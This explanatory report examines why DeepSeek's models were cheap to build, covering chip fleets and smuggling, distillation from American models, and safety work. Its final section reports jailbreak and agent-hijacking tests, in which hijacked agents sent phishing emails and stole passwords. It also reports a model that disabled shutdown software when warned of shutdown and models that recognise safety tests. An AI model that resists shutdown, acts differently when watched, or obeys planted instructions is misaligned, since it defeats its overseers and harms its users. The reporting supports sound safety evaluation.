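SemiAnalysis also counted 10,000 of the older A100s, which brought the total to 60,000. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China stated in a press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips" and that these might have been obtained by evading export controls. But Patel and colleagues had estimated how many chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared for trading, research, training and serving users, not how many it took to develop a model. Five out of six of the chips were also of types that the two companies could have bought legally.

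*US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) quotes Nvidia's reply that it follows the government's directions "to the letter", but this does not show which chips DeepSeek owned.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that the fleet cost about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate, apparently over several years. According to CSIS, the chip count came from anonymous industry sources. The server cost probably does not independently confirm that count. Dividing $1.6 billion by 60,000 chips gives about $27,000 each, a plausible price for a chip and its share of a server, so SemiAnalysis probably multiplied its chip count by typical prices. It is also unclear how many of the H20s had arrived, since Patel and colleagues mention large outstanding orders. They expressed confidence only in a much lower figure of more than $500 million spent on chips.

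DeepSeek's own job advertisements give some support to the idea of a large fleet, since they promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no usage limits. But employers exaggerate in advertisements, and High-Flyer's A100s would have supplied much of the promised number.

The outages that followed R1's release are weak evidence against a large chip fleet. DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new users and blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it ran out of computing capacity. DeepSeek preferred to keep its chips for research, so it could have run short of capacity for users even with a large fleet.

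### Smuggling and remote use

If DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s in China, somebody must have smuggled them. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could still buy H800s and had little need for banned chips. CSIS's industry sources said smugglers were moving H100s into China in large numbers by early 2024. Later that year, The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. DeepSeek could therefore have found sellers before it trained V3.

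The direct accusations against DeepSeek are harder to assess. In June 2025, an unnamed US official told Reuters that the company had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters could not verify how many H100s DeepSeek had. NDTV reports that Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

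A Chinese company could usually rent banned chips legally in another country's data centers until a US rule restricted the practice in November 2026. Renting would have given DeepSeek more compute without adding to its fleet or breaking the law, so evidence that it used H100s would not prove that it had smuggled any.

American prosecutors have since brought very large smuggling cases. In March 2026, they charged three people at the server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion in AI servers to China and using fake equipment to deceive an inspector, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). In other cases, a front company commonly buys the chips legally, names a false customer in the paperwork and has a broker in Southeast Asia redirect the shipment, according to *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026).

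The scale of these cases makes SemiAnalysis's estimate more believable. At $27,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost about $270 million, around a tenth of the sum in the Super Micro case. But charging a supplier does not show which Chinese companies got the chips, and even proof that DeepSeek bought some would not show that it used them for V3.

### Blackwells and the chips behind V4

In 2026 the dispute shifted to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. The Information had reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. Its unnamed sources said the chips passed inspection in foreign data centers before smugglers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia called the story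 far-fetched (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*).

In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official then repeated the central accusation, saying that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

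The same official expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs that it had used American chips. That may be right, but it makes the accusation hard to test, because finding no such signs would not count against it. A government may have good intelligence it cannot publish, so the claim deserves some weight, but less than one outsiders can check.

DeepSeek released V4 two months later, but the release did not settle the matter. Huawei said that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, according to The Daily Star. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

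Some journalists treated this partial statement as a full account. Gordon wrote that DeepSeek had said it used Huawei's Ascend chips to train its new model, and Tom's Hardware concluded that V4 had avoided the Nvidia supply chain "entirely". Quartz (2026) more accurately reported that nobody outside the company knew how the training had been split between Nvidia and Huawei chips. The reports about V4 made DeepSeek look less dependent on banned American chips than the evidence showed, while the earlier claim that it had 50,000 H100s had the opposite effect.

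DeepSeek's own paper suggests that Nvidia chips played a part. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training software that uses a separate memory buffer for each "SM" when adding up the corrections to the model's parameters. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the processing blocks in its chips, so DeepSeek wrote at least some of V4's training software for Nvidia hardware. This does not show which chips it used for the final runs, and both Hopper and Blackwell chips have SMs.

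DeepSeek did not need Blackwells to train a model of V4-Pro's size. Training such a model takes three times as much arithmetic as training V3, or about 7.8 million GPU-hours on H800s working at the same rate as they did for V3. The 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate could finish that in just over a month. Blackwells would have saved time and left other chips free for research, but they would not have changed the amount of arithmetic.

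### What a larger fleet explains

A larger fleet of chips helps explain how DeepSeek found the methods that made V3 cheap. McKenna reports that Gavin Baker, the investor who objected to the $6 million figure, thought the earlier research must have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and required much larger clusters. DeepSeek may have needed much less.

Spending at other AI companies suggests that DeepSeek's research compute cost $26 million to $61 million, or 13 million to 30 million GPU-hours at $2 each. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have needed about 9 to 20 months to do this work, while 20,000 H100s and H800s could have done it in one or two months. A large fleet would have let DeepSeek test ideas and drop the bad ones much faster.

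DeepSeek could have done the research without smuggling chips. An A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H800, so High-Flyer's 10,000 legally bought A100s could have handled the work in roughly 6 to 13 months if its trading business had not needed them.

None of this makes V3's final run more expensive. It took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours whether DeepSeek owned 2,048 chips or 50,000.

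## How much distillation from American models explains

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that another company paid for. If V3 or R1 learned from American models, DeepSeek could have reported its own GPU-hours accurately and still left out part of the work that went into its models. There is good evidence that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have used American models to produce training data. How much they gained from it is far less certain, but some accusers assume that it must have been important because it happened.

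### What each form saves

In the original technical sense of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token (RLHF Book, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*). Those probabilities hold more information than the single token the teacher picks, so the student can learn from less text. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, an open family of models, used their 8-billion-parameter model to teach three smaller ones. The students trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the teacher, and took 2 to 10 times less compute than other developers' small models. That comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which was about 12 times as much as for the three students combined.

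Outsiders cannot do this with Claude or ChatGPT, because the APIs do not reveal the necessary probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Chinese companies therefore have to work with the text American models produce, which they can use in several ways.

| Form | What the developer saves | What remains to be done |
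|---|---|---|
| Training on a stronger model's answers | Paying experts to write answers, or generating and checking many failed attempts | Pretraining, choosing the questions, most reinforcement learning |
| Training on its written reasoning | Much of the early trial and error in learning to reason | Pretraining, and reinforcement learning to go beyond the examples |
| Using it to grade the student's answers | Human ratings, or a separate grading model | Generating the answers, which takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning |
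| Accidental uptake from web pages | An unknown amount of work on data | All the usual stages of training |

None of these forms of distillation replaces pretraining, which accounted for nearly all of V3's training cost, so copied answers could not have reduced the $5.576 million figure by much. They could have made the models better for the same compute, or reduced DeepSeek's need for experiments and expert-written data, which the figure doesn't include.

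A model can learn much more from another model's written reasoning than from answers alone. In an experiment from *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned from three American models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it scored 0.8% before this training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers, and 52% to 55% after training on the American models' reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training on answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and training on reasoning raised it to only 12% to 16%. The large gain on the easier GSM8K problems may have come partly from the model learning to write out steps it could already perform.

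American companies have reason to hide their models' full reasoning, and Lambert suspects that fear of distillation led Google to hide Gemini's. A distiller can try to get around this by asking the model to reconstruct its reasoning afterward.

### OpenAI's accusation and DeepSeek's answer

In January 2025, OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Lambert describes a more specific allegation that DeepSeek had bypassed the API's restrictions to obtain hidden reasoning. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. When R1 came out, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. But evidence that DeepSeek collected the data would not show that R1 learned from it, let alone that R1 needed it.

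DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees for the R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, *Scientific American* reported. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that V3's base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. However, some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek accepts that V3 may have indirectly acquired knowledge from those models. These statements do not cover the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3, some of which it reused for R1.

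DeepSeek's test results limit how much copied reasoning could have contributed. R1-Zero, which learned without examples of reasoning, scored 77.9% on the 2024 mathematics competition, and R1 scored 79.8%. On graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero outscored R1, 75.8% to 71.5%. DeepSeek began R1 by fine-tuning V3's base model on a few thousand readable examples, and the resulting model scored only 59% on the competition. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74%, and later stages of training raised it to 79.8%.

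R1's additional training helped more with following instructions and competitive programming, where R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it made the readable examples from R1-Zero's own answers, which V3 and human annotators rewrote. But even if DeepSeek had copied all the examples from OpenAI, they could explain little of R1's ability in mathematics.

Accidental uptake is harder to rule out, because reinforcement learning builds on good answers that a model already produces some of the time. DeepSeek says V3's base model was trained on a lot of written reasoning in mathematical and programming text, and AI models may have written some of it. To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released a month before OpenAI previewed o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 competition, against 7.9% for Alibaba's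 own instruction-following version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out too early to have learned from o1's reasoning, but it could still have been trained on answers from older models, and even after reinforcement learning it scored far below R1.

Outside experts mostly accepted DeepSeek's account. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 had persuaded him that the method probably worked well enough without them.

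Microsoft has also trained a model to develop reasoning from scratch, according to Beren Millidge's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, doubts that Microsoft managed to remove every trace of other models' reasoning from its training text. Replications can show that DeepSeek did not need to copy o1, but they cannot show that it didn't.

### Anthropic's counts

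In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models, according to Lawfare. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) gave counts for three Chinese companies. Anthropic added Alibaba in June. The figures for Alibaba appear in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, a Washington think tank.

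The table converts the exchanges into tokens, first at an assumed 5,000 tokens each and then at the 10,000 to 25,000 that Lambert considers plausible.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Dates of the activity | Tokens at 5,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | 0.75 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given | 17 billion | 34 to 85 billion |
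| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given, but still under way when Anthropic detected it | 65 billion | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 144 billion | 288 to 720 billion |

Anthropic traced the February campaigns through IP addresses and request details, which in DeepSeek's case led to particular researchers. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is strong evidence of deliberate distillation, but it comes from a competitor, and SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts.

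DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude probably came too late to affect V3 or R1. Anthropic disclosed them 13 months after R1's release, and Lambert assumed they were meant for V4 or another later model. In a list published in September 2026, the earliest Claude model that the US government accuses DeepSeek of distilling is Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a month after R1. If the list is complete, DeepSeek's use of Claude could not have helped the original V3 or R1.

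The number of DeepSeek exchanges was also small. Alibaba averaged 640,000 a day, so it would have matched DeepSeek's total in less than six hours. Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model and thought Anthropic had listed the company first because Americans had heard of it.

### Why the share of tokens is a poor measure

At 5,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges come to:

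150,000 × 5,000 = 0.75 billion tokens

V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 20,000 times as many. By that comparison, the exchanges look trivial. But the set of examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 was much smaller:

804,745 examples × 5,355 tokens ≈ 4.3 billion tokens

The exchanges equal about 17% of that set, or as much as 87% if each contained 25,000 tokens. The same traffic can therefore look negligible or substantial, depending on which stage of training it is compared with. The exchanges probably came after R1, so the comparison shows only how much they might matter to a model trained in a similar way.

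Neither percentage measures their value, because fine-tuning examples target particular skills, while pretraining text is mostly ordinary writing that teaches a model about language and the world. R1's fine-tuning set was 0.03% as large as V3's pretraining text, yet it was enough to teach much smaller models to reason well.

An exchange may also yield very little text for training. A stronger model used as a grader may return only a score, but that score can influence what a student model learns from thousands of tokens of its own work. DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers, and others to get replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. Lambert notes that developers also use many tokens cleaning up existing data to get a few good examples.

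According to Lambert, researchers have many times seen more text from a strong model make a student model worse, because the new examples can interact badly with the rest of the training data. Anthropic's counts omit any traffic it missed and everything sent to other companies' models.

### The US government's case

In April 2026, a White House memo accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The White House did not present distilled models as full substitutes for American ones. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"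 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hid where the requests came from. The agencies concluded from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' model development. But scale can only show that a company found distillation worth paying for, not how good its models would have been without it.

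The dates in the advisory's evidence on V3 and R1 are seriously inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train the two models. At least eight came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after mid-2025, outside the advisory's own date range. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to V3 and R1, but then the list provides little evidence about the releases that made the company famous.

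Of the models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available before V3 and R1. DeepSeek could have used them to improve V3's general answers, but they are unlikely sources of R1's reasoning. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 9.3% on a mathematics competition, while R1 scored 79.8%. The list does not include o1, the only OpenAI model that could plausibly have been the source of R1's strong reasoning.

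The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. The figure does exclude data, but buying model outputs is cheap. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, a set of examples as large as the one used to fine-tune R1 would have cost about $260,000, less than 5% of the V3 figure, not counting discarded answers. A distiller saves much more by not having to develop the stronger model.

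### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The results, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), suggest that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

Developers described several examples in their own papers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported training an Alibaba model on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they made from about 5,000 selected o1 answers. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents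 working on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organize such work.

These papers are better evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs than anonymous accusations are, but they describe particular skills in particular models and do not show how much distillation contributed to China's best models overall. Distillation is also legal and common in other countries, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

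American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, warning that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

### Experiments that measure the benefit

DeepSeek's research includes one of the clearest tests of what distillation can do. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model, with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and trained another copy only on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1.

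| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 mathematics competition | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every test and took little compute to train. One pass through the examples took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a four-thousandth of V3's pretraining compute, by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation than from reinforcement learning, which needs enormous compute and may still not match distillation's results.

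The experiment does not show that R1 gained as much from American models. The student was smaller than R1 and learned from a large set of complete reasoning examples, whereas OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden. The student also scored lower than R1, and DeepSeek thought that surpassing the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) used these results to estimate how much distillation can reduce the compute a model needs. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach the same score on the graduate-level science test, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. Because the estimates differ so much between tests, relying on a single benchmark can be misleading.

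Epoch AI therefore looked for evidence across a broader range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from but only slightly worse on many tests. The gap is larger on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

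Epoch AI concludes that a company could use distillation to approach the best models' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy, partly because one example is measured in training text and another in model size. This is a rough estimate of what distillation can achieve today, and applying it to V3 would require evidence that V3 learned from American models in a comparable way.

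### The dispute over its importance

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the progress of the companies it accused depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI and reasoning the most valuable thing to copy.

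Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP is alarmed by distillation but also recognizes real Chinese engineering gains. It warns that benchmark scores cannot be used to separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

Much of the disagreement is about where a modern model's ability comes from. Lambert and Millidge think distillation mainly gives a model a starting point by showing it what good reasoning in a new field looks like. The model must then improve through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which another company's model cannot make for it. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that distillation is becoming less important as developers spend more on this later stage.

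Lambert was responding to the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that Chinese companies also distill during reinforcement learning and that this practice was becoming more important. Anthropic's observation that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader gives his argument some support. But Lambert thinks the number of requests was too small to have much effect and that the strongest American models are too expensive for grading on a large scale.

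Lambert also disagrees with the government about Kimi K3, a recent model. The September advisory states that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3, though the agencies may have seen traffic that he has not.

The value of distillation also depends on what Chinese companies would do without it. According to Millidge, American developers pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Chinese companies copy American models largely because that is cheaper. He thinks they could instead hire experts in China, or have their own models attempt each problem many times and train on the best answers. Lambert says the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that openly available models may be easier to learn from. Both men work for or with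 developers that use such data, so they have practical experience but also a reason to defend the practice. If they are right, losing access to American models would raise Chinese companies' costs and slow their entry into new fields, but not stop their progress.

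## Whether lighter safety work made the models cheaper

The remaining explanation, that DeepSeek saved money by doing less safety work than American developers, cannot account for the low cost of V3's final training run. Tests largely show that DeepSeek's models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones, but teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes very little compute.

### Who made the savings claim

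DJ Sampath, an executive at the networking company Cisco, came close to claiming that lighter safety work made R1 cheaper in early 2025, just after Cisco had tested the model. He told Wired that R1 might have been cheaper to build, but that "the investment has perhaps not gone into thinking through" its safety and security, according to TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. An opinion column in The Japan Times (2025) argued that the billions American companies had spent on infrastructure now looked less like waste and more like the price of pioneering the technology and "keeping the lead with more secure services". Neither Sampath nor the column estimated the size of any saving.

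Cisco's own write-up of the test instead suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", which would make weak safety a result of the low cost, not a cause of it. One of the methods it listed was distillation, but by Cisco's description, DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from R1, which could not have weakened R1 itself.

CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* accused the company of sacrificing protections for speed. OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that Chinese models were "actively cutting corners" on safe training and release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Both accusations could be true even if DeepSeek saved little money by doing less safety work.

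### The 2025 tests

Cisco's researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful tasks. They ran a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The program succeeded on all 50 requests against DeepSeek's R1. It succeeded on 26% against OpenAI's o1, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, and on 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

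Futurism pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1, at 96%. The difference is two answers out of 50. The version Cisco tested has 405 billion parameters and needed about ten times as much compute per training token as V3, so a much more expensive American model had nearly the same weakness as R1.

CSIS almost certainly made two American models look safer than they were by reporting the share of attacks that succeeded as the share blocked. It wrote that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of harmful prompts and Google's Gemini 64%. SecurityWeek puts the success rate of attacks at 36% to 96% for every model other than R1 and o1, so GPT-4o cannot have failed only 14% of the time. If it failed 86% of the time, it was much closer to R1 than to o1, although OpenAI made both GPT-4o and o1.

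CAISI, the US government's testing body, found a wider gap in September 2025. The most secure of the three DeepSeek models it examined was R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

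According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights instead of using the companies' own services. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other models tested. The test therefore left out any filters that DeepSeek applies to its own service.

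In the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reported testing R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as superior when R1 was combined with a separate "risk control system". It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives. A company's assessment of its own product deserves some suspicion, but the comparison with GPT-4o roughly fits Cisco's results, since GPT-4o also failed most of Cisco's tests.

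A determined user could also remove the safeguards of many American models. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed" and said the same of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, all of which customers could train further.

### The 2026 tests

Newer Chinese models refuse direct harmful requests far more often than older ones did, but most still comply under attack. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with serious harm, yet its safeguards failed 98% to 100% of the time under attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% under attack. Both companies had evidently trained their models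 to refuse, but attacks could bypass that training.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that no hijacking attack succeeded against it, although CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and task. The model also refused most of 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. However, it never refused to develop software exploits as an agent, and it answered many more sensitive biology questions than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters on and the Chinese models without any, which may explain part of the biology gap with American models.

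GLM-5.2 is some evidence against the idea that a small budget leads to weak safeguards, because Z.ai's research compute budget has been a small fraction of OpenAI's.

DeepSeek's own models have also improved. In October 2026, the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI published 34 evaluations of a V4.1-Flash release, which it ran through DeepSeek's public API without funding from the company. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including blackmail scenarios. But when warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. That rate fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

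Such results may make the models look safer than they are. Fangcun noticed that V4.1-Flash often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same of V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study, found that leading closed models also break down under repeated attempts, and that models rank differently when they are tested with whole conversations as well as single prompts.

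### The arithmetic of safety training

All of V3's post-training, including any safety training, took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 0.2%, and cost $10,000. If proper safety training had cost ten times that much, adding it would have raised V3's total cost from $5.576 million to $5.676 million, an increase of less than 2%. Safety training would have had to use about 560 times as many GPU-hours as V3's entire post-training to double the total.

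This measures only what DeepSeek spent, not what its rivals spent. But V3 was about four to nine times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose exact cost is uncertain. For missing safety training to explain that gap alone, it would have had to make up between 75% and 89% of Sonnet's training cost. Pretraining compute is a better comparison, because developers normally teach a model to refuse requests only after pretraining. V3 needed about half as much of it as Llama 3 70B and still scored higher.

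R1 gives a more direct estimate, because DeepSeek described its safety training. It collected 106,000 prompts with answers marked as safe or unsafe, and used them to train a scoring model with the same architecture as R1. The scoring model read each example once, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens. If every example had been that long, the training would have required:

106,000 × 8,192 × 6 × 37 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

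That is about 1/17,000 of V3's pretraining compute. If the chips had worked as efficiently as they did for V3, this compute would have cost about $300. Marking the answers may well have cost more, but DeepSeek's cost figures leave out such labor.

DeepSeek used scores for safety and helpfulness in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek said it limited their use because with more steps the model could learn to exploit the scoring model instead of giving better answers. The limit would have saved little money, since R1's own training run cost $82,000 in total.

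### Where safety work does cost money

Most of the expensive safety work happens outside the final training run.

| Safety work | Main cost | Included in V3's $5.576 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Chip time and labeled examples | Chip time only |
| Designing and running tests | Staff | No |
| Testing by outside experts | Fees, staff time and delay | No |
| Filters that check requests and answers | Extra compute during use | No |
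| Holding back a finished model | Lost sales and a less up-to-date product | No |

An American company that spends heavily on safety work will have a larger total budget than DeepSeek, but that work won't make its final training runs cost more. Safety work may therefore explain a little of the difference between companies' total spending, the subject of the Japan Times column. But the billions the column mentioned went on infrastructure, which companies need mainly to train and run models.

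Published figures for safety spending are scarce. Epoch AI's upper estimate of Anthropic's non-compute spending covers all of Anthropic's employees, so it reveals little about the cost of safety staff. Automated tests can be extremely cheap. Cisco said its R1 assessment cost less than $50 in total, presumably excluding the researchers' time.

Safety filters add to the cost of inference and so could affect prices. But a filter as large as R1 that read every request and answer would only about double the compute, while o1's price was 27 times R1's. DeepSeek also has its own risk control system, so it has not avoided this cost entirely.

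### Whether safety training makes models less capable

Skipping safety work could also save money indirectly. If safety training makes a model less capable, a developer that does it has to spend more on compute to reach the same test scores as a rival that skips it.

DeepSeek's results for R1 show little sign that safety training greatly reduced performance. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the model's scores before and after the last stage of reinforcement learning, which included the safety training. Of 21 scores, 18 rose and three fell. The largest fall was on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese, from 66.9% to 63.7%, possibly because the model had begun to refuse some questions. The same stage also trained reasoning and helpfulness, and gains from that training may have hidden a loss from safety training. DeepSeek did isolate the effect of another restriction, and found that performance dropped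 slightly when it rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, which made the reasoning easier to read.

The 2026 tests support the same conclusion. Struppek and colleagues found that V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming after a jailbreak, so its refusals were largely separate from its skills. This does not show what the model would have been like without safety training.

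Filters can lower test scores by blocking harmless requests. CAISI switched off the American companies' filters when it compared their models' abilities with GLM-5.2's, so filters did not make the gap in ability look smaller than it was.

### Distilled models and missing safeguards

Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude and warned that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", TechRound reports. In its April 2026 memo, the White House said distillation lets foreign companies deliberately remove security protocols and release models that match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International.

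A model distilled from another model's answers plausibly starts with few safeguards. If those answers are solutions to math and programming problems, they will include few refusals, and the filters that an American company runs alongside its model don't transfer at all. But a developer who starts from scratch doesn't inherit any safeguards either. Both have to add their own, so distillation saves money on capabilities but not on safety.

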